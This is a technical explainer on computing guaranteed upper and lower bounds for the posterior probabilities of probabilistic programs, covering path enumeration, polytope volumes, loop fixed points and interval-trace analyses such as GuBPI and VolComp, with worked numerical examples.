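# Guaranteed Upper and Lower Bounds on the Posterior Probabilities of Probabilistic Programs

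## What a guaranteed bound on a program's probability says

A probabilistic program is a computer program that can draw values at random and condition on observed data. The textbook by van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, treats such a program as a simulator of a random process, together with a record of observations of that process. Statisticians write models in this form, and engineers use it for risk analysis, medical decisions and the control of machines. They usually want the program to give them a probability, but for most sizeable programs nobody can work it out exactly. Running the program many times gives an estimate, whereas a certified (or guaranteed) bound is a number proven to lie above or below the true probability. Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani (2013), in *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs*, computed pairs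 of these bounds, which gave each query an interval containing the true probability.

A very small program is enough to show most of the ideas.

```
x = uniform(0, 1)
y = uniform(0, 1)
return x + y >= 1.8
```

The pair (x, y) is a random point in a square of side 1. The points with x + y ≥ 1.8 fill a right triangle in one corner, whose two short sides have length 0.2. Its area, 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02, is the exact probability that the program returns "true". Because the answer is known, the program is a good test for any bounding method.

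### Traces, weights and conditioning

A run's trace is the list of random values the program draws, in order, such as (0.95, 0.91). The program's result is a function of the trace (here "true", since the sum is 1.86). *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) takes every draw to be uniform between 0 and 1. This loses no generality, because a suitable function turns a uniform draw into a draw from any other distribution on the real numbers. A trace with n draws is then a point in an n-dimensional cube, and the probability of a set of such traces is its volume.

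Conditioning gives each run a second number, its weight, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor at each observation. In hard conditioning, the factor is 1 if the run agrees with the observation and 0, which discards the run, if it does not. In soft conditioning, the factor is a likelihood, which measures how well the run's values account for the datum. Learning that x is at least 0.9 is a hard condition. If we learn only that a coin with probability x of heads landed heads, the weight is x, so a run with x = 0.9 counts three times as much as a run with x = 0.3.

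Beutner and colleagues use another example, in which a lost pedestrian starts within 3 km of home and takes random steps of up to 1 km in either direction until reaching home. A step counter then shows a total of 1.1 km, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1 km. The problem is to infer where the walk started. On the trace (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8), the start is 0.3 km from home, the first step goes 0.2 km away from home and the second goes 0.7 km towards it. The total is 0.9 km, two standard deviations below the reading, and the weight is the height of the normal curve there, about 0.54. A walk of exactly 1.1 km would get a weight of about 3.99, since weights are not probabilities and may exceed 1. The program's traces have no maximum length because the walk can take any number of steps.

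The unnormalised mass of an event U adds up the weights of all the traces s whose result lies in U:

$$M(U) = \int_{\{s \,:\, \text{result}(s) \in U\}} w(s)\, ds$$

If traces differ in length, the integral includes a sum over lengths. The normalising constant Z is the same integral over all runs that end, whatever their result. The posterior probability of U, which is its probability given the observations, is M(U)/Z. The three versions of the running example give the following results for the event x + y ≥ 1.8.

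| Observation | Weight of a run | M(U) | Z | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| x ≥ 0.9 | 1 or 0 | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| A coin of bias x lands heads | x | 0.0187 | 0.5 | 0.037 |

Under hard conditioning, Z is the probability of the evidence. Under soft conditioning, it is the average weight. *Semantics for probabilistic programming* (Staton, Yang and colleagues, 2016) gives a program that returns "true" with probability 0.25 and weight 5, and "false" with probability 0.75 and weight 2. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives masses of 1.25 and 1.5, so Z is 2.75 and the posterior probabilities are about 0.45 and 0.55. Dividing by Z fails if Z is zero or infinite.

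Both failures occur in very short programs. One program in Saad (2026), *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, draws x from a standard normal distribution and multiplies the weight by exp(x²), which makes Z infinite. Another program draws x and y uniformly and requires 2x − y to equal a given number exactly. A run satisfies this condition with probability zero, so Z is zero, even though the underlying statistical problem has a sensible answer.

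The quotient M(U)/Z can mislead even when Z is finite and positive. In one of Saad's examples, a fair coin decides whether a datum comes from a uniform draw between 0 and 1 or from a second coin flip that gives 0 or 1. The datum is exactly 1. The uniform branch gets weight 1 (a density) and the coin branch gets weight 1/2 (a probability), so the quotient gives the coin branch a posterior of 1/3. Probability theory gives it 1, because a continuous draw hits the value 1 with probability zero. Saad concludes that soft conditioning is best understood as defining an unnormalised measure, which only sometimes has a meaning as a conditional probability. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) makes the similar point that not every program with weights comes from a joint model of data and results. A proof about M(U)/Z covers only the quotient that the code defines, so whoever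 wrote the observations has to make sure that this quotient is the probability they wanted.

### Exact, estimated and certified answers

Sometimes the integrals have a closed form. Suppose a coin's bias x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the coin lands heads. The posterior density of x is then 2x, and the probability that x exceeds 0.7 is exactly 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. Van de Meent and colleagues stress that such cases are lucky. In their model of Captchas, the distorted-text puzzles on websites, just summing over the hidden characters takes exponential time. Software can solve some problems exactly that are too hard to solve by hand. The language Roulette, which *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (2026) uses, finds Z exactly by translating the program into a logical form that makes the sum easier. But the exact solvers that Beutner and colleagues list do not work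 on recursive programs such as the pedestrian's walk. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong write in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) that exact methods for discrete programs with loops need a user to supply the shape of the answer in advance, and finding that shape is arguably the hard part.

Sampling works on far more programs. By the law of large numbers, the average over the runs converges to the true value, but only in the limit. Ten thousand runs of the running example give an estimate with a typical error of 0.0014 around the true 0.02. With a hundred runs, there is a 13% chance (0.98 to the hundredth power) that none lands in the triangle. The estimate is then 0, and the textbook formula also gives a standard error of 0, so the confidence interval has zero width and excludes the true value. Better formulas avoid this problem, but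 even a correct 99% confidence interval misses the true value in about one experiment in a hundred.

That is the best case for sampling, with independent runs and no observations. When observations are unlikely, most runs are worthless, and practitioners turn to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move step by step from one likely trace to another. Zaiser and colleagues note that these methods typically have no strong guarantee on the error after a finite time. On the pedestrian program, Beutner and colleagues ran importance sampling, which averages weighted runs, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more sophisticated method, in the widely used system Pyro. The two histograms disagreed. Pyro's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo histogram lay outside the certified bounds, so it could be rejected. Zaiser and colleagues attribute the error to an undocumented assumption in Pyro's code that every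 run makes the same number of random draws. More samples would not have helped. The importance-sampling histogram lay inside the bounds, which makes it plausible but does not prove it right.

A guaranteed bound has no sampling error because it is computed without sampling. Simple cases can be worked out by hand. If x and y are drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], then x + y ≥ 1.8 requires both to be at least 0.8. The event therefore fits inside a square of side 0.2, and its probability is at most 0.04. Whenever x and y are both at least 0.9, their sum is at least 1.8, so the probability is at least 0.01. The interval [0.01, 0.04] is wide, but it must contain the true probability. Further work, such as splitting the ranges of x and y into smaller intervals, can narrow these bounds but cannot prove them wrong.

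Real tools produce much wider intervals than that. On one benchmark query, an earlier tool that Beutner and colleagues used for comparison gave [0.4400, 3.0956], while their own tool, GuBPI, gave [0.8682, 0.9666]. An upper bound of 3.0956 on a probability is true but useless, since no probability exceeds 1. A wide guaranteed interval gives less information but still contains the true probability, whereas a narrow estimate without a guarantee may not.

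A bound is guaranteed only if the proof is sound and the software implements it correctly. For one query in the same comparison, the earlier tool gave [0.5515, 0.5632] and GuBPI gave [0.0003, 0.0004]. Both intervals were presented as guaranteed, but they don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. Sampling can't prove a bound, but it is a quick way to catch one that is wrong by this much.

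### Loops

A loop has no fixed number of draws, so its probability is not a single integral over a cube. The standard device is an equation that relates the loop's value before an iteration to its value after it. Let f be the quantity of interest once the loop has stopped: 1 if the run ended in the event, 0 if not. Write V(s) for the expected value of f when the loop starts in state s. In the form that Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2019), in *Aiming Low Is Harder*, use, up to notation,

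$$V(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if the loop stops in } s \\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')] & \text{if it runs once more and reaches } s' \end{cases}$$

The value now is the average of the values one iteration later. For example, suppose a machine draws a fresh x and y each round, fails if x + y ≥ 1.8, shuts down safely if x + y < 1, and otherwise repeats. These outcomes have probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.48. The probability p that the machine ever fails therefore satisfies p = 0.02 + 0.48p, which gives p = 1/26, or about 0.0385.

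This equation has one solution, but when an equation has several, the true value is the smallest, called the least fixed point. For example, a loop that never stops has the equation p = p, which every number satisfies, but the probability that it ends in any given event is 0 because it never ends.

No algorithm can compute the least fixed point for loops in general. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) describes how to approximate it from below by starting with 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. For the machine this gives 0.02, then 0.0296, then 0.0342, which are the probabilities of failure within one, two and three rounds. Each is a certified lower bound. To get an upper bound, one guesses a value and checks that the right-hand side does not increase it. For a guess of 0.04, the right-hand side gives 0.0392, which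 is no larger, and Hark and colleagues recall a classical theorem by which this check alone proves p ≤ 0.04. The corresponding check for lower bounds, that the right-hand side does not decrease the guess, is unsound without extra conditions.

Two tools can also give different posterior probabilities for the same program if it may run forever, because they follow different conventions for normalizing. Take a program that flips a fair coin, returns 1 on heads and loops forever on tails, with no observations. Beutner and colleagues divide by the total weight of the runs that end, so the posterior probability of the result 1 is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Zaiser and colleagues divide by 1 minus the probability of a failed observation, and get 0.5/1 = 0.5. The two conventions agree if a program with hard conditioning stops with probability 1.

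### Writing the query down

A query must be stated precisely before anyone can compute a bound. An event is a yes-or-no property of the result, such as x + y ≥ 1.8, and its probability is the expected value of a function that is 1 when the property holds and 0 otherwise. An expectation replaces that function with a quantity, such as x + y, whose average is 1, or the number of rounds before the machine stops. A tail probability is the probability that a quantity exceeds a large value. For example, the machine runs for more than n rounds with probability 0.48ⁿ, which is about 0.00065 for ten rounds.

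A method that bounds one of these may not bound another. *Parallelizable Feynman-Kac Models for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2026) shows this for analyses that cut long runs short. The runs that are not cut short still give a lower bound on the expectation of any nonnegative quantity, but a finite upper bound needs a finite cap on the quantity. Such a cap exists for an event, where it is 1, but not for a count of rounds.

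The query must also specify its evidence, if any, and whether the condition is hard or soft. The table above has three different posteriors for the same event.

A claim of safety requires an upper bound on the probability of harm. If a requirement allows harm with probability 0.05, the hand-made interval [0.01, 0.04] shows that the running example meets it. If the requirement allows only 0.005, the lower end of the interval shows that the program breaks it. If it allows 0.03, the interval doesn't show whether the program meets it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, count a "reliable and sound upper bound" on the probability of violating a safety specification as one such guarantee. They also accept a weaker kind, an estimate of an upper bound that converges as computing power grows.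 *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the weaker kind, estimating upper bounds on harm for a verifier to compare with an acceptable level of risk. Even a cautiously constructed estimate of an upper bound may lie below the true probability, so it is not a guaranteed bound.

When a program conditions on evidence, a safety claim needs both an upper bound on the harmful mass M(U) and a lower bound on Z, because the posterior is M(U)/Z and a small Z can make it large. Suppose an analysis of the running example with the condition x ≥ 0.9 has proved that M(U) is at most 0.02 and that Z is at least 0.05. The posterior is then at most 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 (its actual value is 0.15). If the analysis had proved only that Z is positive, the bound of 0.02 on M(U) would not rule out a posterior of 1.

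## Enumerating program paths and measuring their volume

The running example required only the area of a single triangle. The same geometric approach works for larger programs once their traces are divided into pieces with simple shapes, and the program's branches determine those pieces. A path is one route through the code, with a definite outcome at every branch, so all the traces on a path satisfy the same conditions. A program without loops has finitely many paths. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in it.

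### From branches to polytopes

Symbolic execution finds the paths. It runs the program with names such as x and y in place of numbers, and at each branch it follows both outcomes and records the condition that each requires. A solver checks whether any values satisfy the conditions collected so far. If none do, the route is impossible and the search drops it. Here is a variation on the running example:

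```
x = uniform(0, 1)
y = uniform(0, 1)
if x < 0.5:
    s = x + y
else:
    s = 2 * x
return s >= 1.8
```

The "if" and the final comparison give four paths. One of them requires x < 0.5 and x + y ≥ 1.8, which is impossible because x + y stays below 1.5. The only path to "true" therefore requires x ≥ 0.5 and 2x ≥ 1.8, which reduces to x ≥ 0.9 and has probability 0.1. The two paths to "false" have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The three path probabilities add up to 1, as they should.

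If a program only adds its draws, multiplies them by constants and compares the results, every condition is a linear inequality. The points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities form a polytope, which is a polygon in two dimensions and a solid with flat faces in three. When the draws are uniform on [0, 1], the polytope's volume is the path's probability. The original running example has one path to "true", with the conditions 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 1.8. Its polytope is the triangle with corners (0.8, 1), (1, 0.8) and (1, 1), so the probability of "true" is the triangle's area, which is exactly 0.02.

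A hard condition such as x ≥ 0.9 adds an inequality that shrinks the polytope. Soft conditioning leaves the polytope unchanged but replaces its volume with the integral of the weight over it.

Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser (2012), in *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, applied the procedure to Java programs with whole-number inputs, which requires counting the integer points in a polytope instead of measuring its volume. They counted with LattE, a set of tools for computing exact counts, volumes and integrals over polytopes. One of their programs classifies triangles by their three side lengths, each between −1000 and 1000. Of the 2001³ possible inputs, 1000 are equilateral triangles, and the analysis returned exactly that fraction, 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. Random testing would need about eight million runs, on average, to hit one such input. The rarity of these inputs did not slow the exact count. With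 sides of up to 2³⁰, where equilateral triangles are even rarer, the whole analysis took four seconds.

Adding up path probabilities is exact only if the paths don't overlap. Complete paths never do, because each run follows just one. But when estimating the probability of reaching a particular line, the routes to it may overlap, since one run can reach the line twice. In an example by Geldenhuys and colleagues, two routes to a line each have probability 0.5 and cover the same inputs, so the true probability is 0.5 but the sum is 1. An exact correction for n routes can take 2ⁿ counts, and Geldenhuys and colleagues report the sum instead, which is a valid upper bound but not a valid lower bound.

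### Stopping before the last path

A program with a loop may have infinitely many paths, and even a finite list can be too long to work through. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues observed that a well-chosen finite set of paths is enough to bound the behaviour of the whole program. Suppose that the explored paths have total probability at least 1 − c, and that the probability of following one of them and ending in the event is between a and b. At worst, every unexplored run also ends in the event. At best, none does. Hence

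$$a \;\le\; P(\text{event}) \;\le\; b + c$$

The failing machine from the previous section, which goes on to another round with probability 0.48, shows how this works. The paths that end within three rounds include failures with total probability 0.0342, and the probability of still running after three rounds is c = 0.48³, or 0.1106. The machine's failure probability therefore lies in [0.0342, 0.1448]. This interval is too wide to show that the machine meets a requirement of 0.05, although the true value is 0.0385. Following the paths for seven rounds gives [0.0382, 0.0441], which is narrow enough.

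Like b, c must be proved, so it is calculated from lower bounds on the volumes of the explored paths. Overestimating those volumes would make the unexplored part look smaller than it is. The choice of paths to explore needs no proof because it affects only how small c becomes. An analyst can run the program at random and keep the paths that turn up, since likely paths tend to turn up first. Borges, Filieri and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Solution Space Quantification for Probabilistic Software Analysis*, describe using the total probability of runs that hit a search depth limit as a measure of confidence in the result. The b + c rule instead adds this probability to the bound.

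The upper bound from this rule can never be smaller than c, even if harm is impossible on every explored path and b is therefore 0. To certify a threshold of one in a million, an analysis must explore all but a millionth of the program's probability, however safe the program is.

### The cost of an exact volume

So far the volumes have been easy. In general they are hard to compute, even for a single linear inequality. Let n draws be uniform on [0, 1], and let a₁, …, aₙ be positive numbers. The probability that a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ is at most t is

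$$\frac{1}{n!\,a_1 \cdots a_n}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}} (-1)^{|S|} \max\Bigl(0,\; t - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Bigr)^{n}$$

For x + y ≤ 1.8, the subsets S contribute 1.8², −0.8², −0.8² and 0. Half their sum is 0.98, which leaves 0.02 for the event. With forty draws and forty different coefficients, the formula has more than a trillion terms. Faster methods exist for particular cases, but in 1988 Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved that computing exact volume is #P-hard, even for a cube cut by one inequality. A fast method for every such problem would imply P = NP. The problem is much easier if the number of draws is fixed, and exact tools are practical in low dimensions. Randomised algorithms can approximate volumes quickly even in high dimensions, but they have some chance of error, so their output is an estimate.

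Splitting the conditions into groups with no variables in common lowers the dimension. Borges and colleagues describe an autopilot that calls a human supervisor if the altitude exceeds 9,000 metres, or if the sine of the product of two flap settings exceeds 0.25. With altitude uniform between 0 and 20,000 metres, the high-altitude path has probability 0.55. On the other path, altitude and the flap settings share no condition, so the path's probability is 0.45 times that of the flap condition, which is about 0.417. The autopilot therefore calls the supervisor with probability 0.738. Geldenhuys and colleagues use the same idea, which they call slicing, and their analyses were about seven times slower without it.

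If the exact volume still can't be computed, bounds on it are enough. According to Borges and colleagues, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues get outer bounds from linear programming and inner bounds from a heuristic search called "ray-shooting". Linear programming finds the smallest and largest value of each variable inside a polytope, and these values define a box around it. For the triangle in the running example, the box is the square of side 0.2 that gave the upper end of the interval computed by hand, [0.01, 0.04]. Cutting this square into four and bounding the part of the triangle in each piece from outside and inside narrows the interval to [0.015, 0.03].

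Boxes fit much worse in high dimensions. The probability that ten uniform draws from [0, 1] add up to at least 9.8 is exactly 0.2¹⁰/10!, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The smallest enclosing box requires every draw to be at least 0.8 and has a volume of about 10⁻⁷, which is 3.6 million times too large. Splitting the box helps, but the number of pieces along the sloping face grows quickly with the dimension.

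Borges and colleagues reran the benchmarks for VolComp, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' tool, and compared its intervals with the results of numerical integration in Mathematica.

| Program | Query | Paths to the event | VolComp's interval | Numerical integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation risk calculator | points ≥ 10 | 442 | [0.1343, 0.1343] | 0.1343 |
| Atrial fibrillation risk calculator | pointsErr − points ≤ 5 | 2,260 | [0.9340, 0.9364] | 0.9350 |
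| Robot packing a carton | count ≥ 10 | 821 | [0.0002, 0.0002] | 0.0002 |
| Steering controller | count ≥ 3 | 44 | [0.9390, 1.0000] | 0.9746 |
| Inverted pendulum | pAng ≤ 1 | 1 | [0.0000, 0.1225] | 0.0507 |
| Tank-filling controller | count ≥ 20 | 24 | [0.0000, 1.0000] | 1.0005 |

The number of paths does not predict how wide an interval will be. VolComp was almost exact on a query with 821 paths, but on the pendulum, which has a single path, it could not prove that the probability is above 0. Borges and colleagues attribute the steering controller's wide interval to a very skewed shape, which methods that split and bound are known to handle poorly. On the tank controller, whose 24 paths involve nearly 14,000 conditions, VolComp could not rule out any probability between 0 and 1. Numerical integration did better there, although it returned an impossible probability slightly above 1. On the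 calculator's second query, it took 70 minutes, while VolComp took 13.

VolComp handles only linear conditions. For nonlinear ones, such as those involving the autopilot's sine, Borges and colleagues used interval constraint propagation, which covers all the solutions of a set of conditions with boxes. In one of their examples, x and y are uniform between −1 and 1, and the conditions x ≤ −y and y ≤ x hold with probability exactly 0.25. Four boxes covering 0.375 of the square contain all the solutions, and one of them, covering 0.125, contains only solutions. The boxes alone therefore give the certified interval [0.125, 0.375]. Borges and colleagues instead sampled inside the boxes and got 0.2494, which is much closer to the exact probability but has no guarantee.

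### Too many paths

Thirty "if" statements in a row can produce 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion. If every branch is a fair coin flip, all the paths are equally likely, and an analysis has to explore 99% of them to get c below 0.01.

Path enumeration needs far fewer paths when the branches are uneven. If each of the thirty branches independently goes the rare way with probability 0.01, the 466 paths with at most two rare turns have total probability 0.9967, so c is 0.0033. But bringing c below one in a million takes all 174,437 paths with up to five rare turns. On such a program, path enumeration can therefore reach moderate thresholds with little computation and still need a lot for very small ones. An analyst who knows which rare turns lead to harm can't skip the others, because the b + c rule counts every unexplored run as harmful.

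Geldenhuys and colleagues ran into this growth with a heap, a data structure for keeping items in order of priority. Analysing every sequence of four insertions and deletions took 57 seconds. Triggering a known bug takes a sequence of 14 calls. They could analyse sequences that long only by specifying in advance which calls were insertions and which were deletions, leaving just the inserted and deleted values random. Beutner and colleagues, whose tool GuBPI also measures polytopes for some linear conditions, say that an exponential number of paths is usual for exact and guaranteed methods.

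### Dividing the inputs instead of the paths

An analysis can avoid listing paths by dividing up the input space directly. *Probabilistic Output Analyses for Deterministic Programs* shows how to do this with existing non-probabilistic program analyses. The method assumes that the program makes no random draws, so all the randomness is in its inputs. It divides the inputs into finitely many pieces of known probability and uses an existing analysis to compute, for each piece, a set that contains every possible output. The upper bound on an event's probability adds the probabilities of the pieces whose output set overlaps the event, and the lower bound adds those of the pieces whose output set lies wholly inside it.

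In the running example, cutting x and y into ten equal ranges gives 100 squares with probability 0.01 each. Interval arithmetic bounds x + y on each square by adding the endpoints. On the top corner square, the sum lies between 1.8 and 2, so that square counts towards both bounds. Two more squares straddle the line x + y = 1.8, and three touch it only at a corner. The interval is therefore [0.01, 0.06]. The three squares that only touch the line add nothing to the true probability, but they count towards the upper bound because their closed intervals include 1.8.

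Combining existing analyses can also give better bounds. A sign analysis may prove that a program's output is positive if the program stops, without proving that it stops. The output set must then include "never stops", so the piece can't count towards a lower bound on the probability of a positive output. A separate termination analysis may prove that the program stops, without restricting its output. Intersecting the two output sets leaves only positive outputs, so the piece counts. In the paper's example, each analysis alone gave a lower bound of 0 for one event, so taking the better of the two bounds would also have given 0, but intersecting the output sets gave a positive bound.

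FairSquare, a tool for checking whether decision-making programs treat groups of people fairly, encodes all of a program's paths in one logical formula over the real numbers, in which conditions may be joined by "or" as well as "and". An SMT solver, a program that decides whether such formulas have solutions, helps it find boxes that lie wholly inside the region the formula describes. Integrating the probability density over these boxes gives a lower bound on the event's probability, whether or not the draws are uniform. Applying the same procedure to the formula's negation gives a lower bound on the probability of the complement, and therefore an upper bound on the event's probability. The bounds converge to the exact value in the limit, but if the user stops early, the interval depends on the boxes found so far.

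Researchers are still working on the volume problem behind this approach. In *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas*, Shaw, Sarkar and Meel (2025) study how to compute the volume of the entire region that satisfies a formula with linear conditions over the reals. In a separate paper with the same title, Shaw lists neural networks, software and systems that control physical equipment among the applications.

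The problem with listing paths is especially clear in neural networks. A common type of unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each such unit is a branch, so a network with 100 of them can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* presents an algorithm that computes and repeatedly refines lower and upper bounds on the probabilities of a network's outputs. The algorithm propagates bounds through the network for a whole region of inputs at once, and splits the regions where the answer is still undecided.

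## Splitting random draws into intervals for continuous and recursive programs

The grid of squares at the end of the previous section suits programs that have a fixed number of random inputs and weight every run equally. Beutner and colleagues extended the idea to programs in which the number of draws and the weight can differ from run to run. Their method cuts the range of each draw into intervals and runs the program on those intervals instead of on numbers. This gives certified bounds on the unnormalised mass of an event and on the normalising constant, which together bound the posterior probability.

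### Running a program on intervals

An interval trace is a list of intervals, one for each draw, such as ([0.9, 1], [0.8, 0.9]). It stands for all the traces whose draws lie in the corresponding intervals. These traces form a box, whose volume is their probability.

The program runs once on the whole box, using the interval arithmetic that bounded x + y in the previous section. For any increasing function, it is enough to evaluate the two ends of the interval. On the box above, the running example computes a sum between 1.7 and 1.9. The weight becomes an interval too. If the program also observes that a coin of bias x landed heads, the weight lies between 0.9 and 1.

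An interval may be too wide to determine which branch a program takes. If x and y both lie in [0, 0.5], then x − y lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the test x − y ≤ 0 could be true or false. Beutner and colleagues' tool GuBPI then follows both branches and multiplies the weight on each by [0, 1], because neither branch is certain to occur. The resulting bounds are valid but loose. If one branch multiplies the weight by 50 and the other by 100, a box that leaves the test undecided gets a total weight of [0, 150], although the true weight is always 50 or 100. A tighter rule exists, but it would need to keep many intermediate results in memory.

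For an interval trace t, let vol(t) be its volume, r(t) the interval of its results, and w⁻(t) and w⁺(t) the least and greatest weights. For a set T of interval traces, the two bounds on the mass of an event U are

$$L(U) = \sum_{\substack{t \in T \\ r(t) \subseteq U}} \mathrm{vol}(t)\, w^-(t), \qquad H(U) = \sum_{\substack{t \in T \\ r(t) \cap U \neq \emptyset}} \mathrm{vol}(t)\, w^+(t)$$

These are the sums from the previous section, except that each box now counts at its least weight in the lower bound L and at its greatest weight in the upper bound H. For the event x + y ≥ 1.8, grids of equal squares give these intervals, with the ends rounded outwards:

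| Grid | Boxes | No observation (true value 0.02) | Coin of bias x lands heads (true mass 0.0187) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 100 | [0.01, 0.06] | [0.009, 0.056] |
| 100 by 100 | 10,000 | [0.0190, 0.0231] | [0.0176, 0.0216] |
| 1,000 by 1,000 | 1,000,000 | [0.0199, 0.0204] | [0.0185, 0.0190] |

### Gaps and overlaps

The formulas are valid only for some sets of boxes, because overlaps can make the lower bound count the same runs twice and gaps can make the upper bound miss runs. Beutner and colleagues call a set of interval traces compatible if any two of them have a position at which their intervals share at most an endpoint. They call a set exhaustive if, with probability 1, an infinite sequence of draws begins with values that lie in one of the boxes. The one-draw traces [0, 0.6] and [0.3, 1] together are exhaustive but not compatible. The single trace ([0, 1], [0, 0.6]) is compatible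 but not exhaustive, because it leaves out every run whose second draw exceeds 0.6.

The definition uses infinite sequences because the runs of a recursive program have no common length. Take a program that keeps drawing until a value is at most ½. The traces ([0, ½]), ([½, 1], [0, ½]), ([½, 1], [½, 1], [0, ½]) and so on form an exhaustive set, since the probability of never drawing such a value is zero. But an infinite set of traces can also leave out sequences with positive total probability. Suppose instead that the program stops at the nth draw if that draw exceeds e^(−1/n²). The probability of stopping at each draw shrinks so quickly that the program runs forever with probability e^(−π²/6), or about 0.19. The traces for all the runs that stop therefore miss about 19% of the sequences.

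Both soundness proofs rest on the fact that if a trace lies in a box, its result and weight lie in the intervals computed for that box. Beutner and colleagues prove this by following the ordinary run and the interval run step by step. If a box counts towards the lower bound, every run in it ends in U with a weight of at least w⁻(t), so vol(t) · w⁻(t) is at most the integral of the weight over the box. Compatible boxes overlap only at their edges, which have no volume, so the sum of these terms is at most the integral over all these boxes together, which is at most M(U).

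For the upper bound, the proof extends each finished run to infinite sequences by adding draws that the program never uses, which changes neither the run's weight nor the total mass. If the set of boxes is exhaustive, almost every such sequence begins in one of them. When the run ends in U, that box's result interval meets U, so the sum includes the box with at least the run's weight. Overlapping boxes can only increase the sum. If only an upper bound on the mass of a harmful outcome is needed, the boxes may therefore overlap but must not leave gaps.

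It is better to query the harmful event as a whole than to add up the bounds for the bars of a histogram, because the summed bounds can be looser. On the 10 by 10 grid, the only box surely inside x + y ≥ 1.8 has sums from 1.8 to 2. If an analyst asks separately about sums from 1.8 to 1.9 and from 1.9 to 2, that box is surely inside neither range, so both lower bounds are 0. The two upper bounds, 0.06 and 0.03, add up to 0.09, while the direct query gives 0.06.

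### How close the bounds can get

Beutner and colleagues also prove completeness: under certain assumptions, the bounds can come as close to the true mass as one likes. For any interval I of results and any ε > 0, there is a compatible and exhaustive set of interval traces, possibly infinite, for which

$$H(I) - \varepsilon \;\le\; M(I) \;\le\; L(I) + \varepsilon$$

For each path through the program, the proof uses boxes to fill the region that the path's conditions allow. It then divides the boxes until the least and greatest weights on each are close. The two sums become lower and upper Riemann sums, which converge to the integral.

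The program must terminate almost surely, and it must not use a draw twice in the same expression. The second condition matters because interval arithmetic treats two copies of a draw as if they could vary independently. For example, a program that draws x and returns 0 if x − x ≤ 0, and 1 otherwise, always returns 0. But for x in [0.3, 0.4], interval arithmetic computes [0.3, 0.4] − [0.3, 0.4] = [−0.1, 0.1]. Narrower intervals still give a difference that includes both positive and negative numbers, so with interval arithmetic alone, the bounds on the probability of returning 1 stay at 0 and 1.

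The theorem therefore allows each draw at most once in any branch condition, at most once in any weight expression and at most once in the result. Most examples Beutner and colleagues found in the literature meet this condition. The same draw may still appear in two separate observations. If one observation multiplies the weight by x and another by 1 − x, then for x in [0.4, 0.6], interval arithmetic bounds the product by [0.16, 0.36], although it lies between 0.24 and 0.25. This error vanishes as the boxes shrink.

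Another assumption is that each of the program's built-in functions is continuous on boxes that together fill the space, and that boxes can fill the set of inputs it maps into a given interval, up to a remainder of zero volume. Combinations of the functions must have these properties too. Linear functions and exponentials qualify, and so does multiplication if the point where both factors are zero is left out. Beutner and colleagues point out that a completeness proof in an earlier paper by Beutner and Ong wrongly took the requirement on combinations for granted.

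The bounds can converge slowly even though the method is complete. On an n by n grid, the interval for the running example has width 0.4/n + 1/n², so making it ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many boxes. With ten draws, cutting each range into 100 intervals produces 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ boxes, and a computer that handled a billion boxes a second would need more than 3,000 years to process them.

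Even that grid would give loose bounds for a rare event. The probability that ten uniform draws add up to at least 9.8 is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the grid bounds it between about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 3.0 × 10⁻¹³, so the upper bound is more than ten times too high. An analysis can avoid most of the work by using large boxes far from the event, but about 30 million of the small boxes still overlap the event.

### Weight on runs that the analysis has not followed

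A recursive program may need infinitely many boxes, but a computer can handle only finitely many. This matters little for a lower bound, which stays valid when boxes are left out and can still come arbitrarily close to the true mass with a finite set. An upper bound, however, must account for every run.

For programs without observations, the b + c rule of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues accounts for the remaining runs by adding their total probability, c. Soft conditioning breaks this rule because a weight can exceed 1. *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loop that stops with probability ½ in each round and otherwise multiplies the weight by 3 and repeats. After ten rounds, the probability of still running is only 1/1024, but each of those runs has a weight of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Their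 weighted mass is 57.7, slightly more than that of all the runs that have stopped. It grows by half in every round, and the normalising constant is infinite.

The rule also fails when the normalising constant is finite. With a factor of 1.5 in place of 3, the constant is exactly 2. The runs that last beyond ten rounds have probability 0.00098 but contribute 0.113 to the constant. Adding c to the mass of the finished runs would give a supposed upper bound of about 1.89, which is below the true value of 2.

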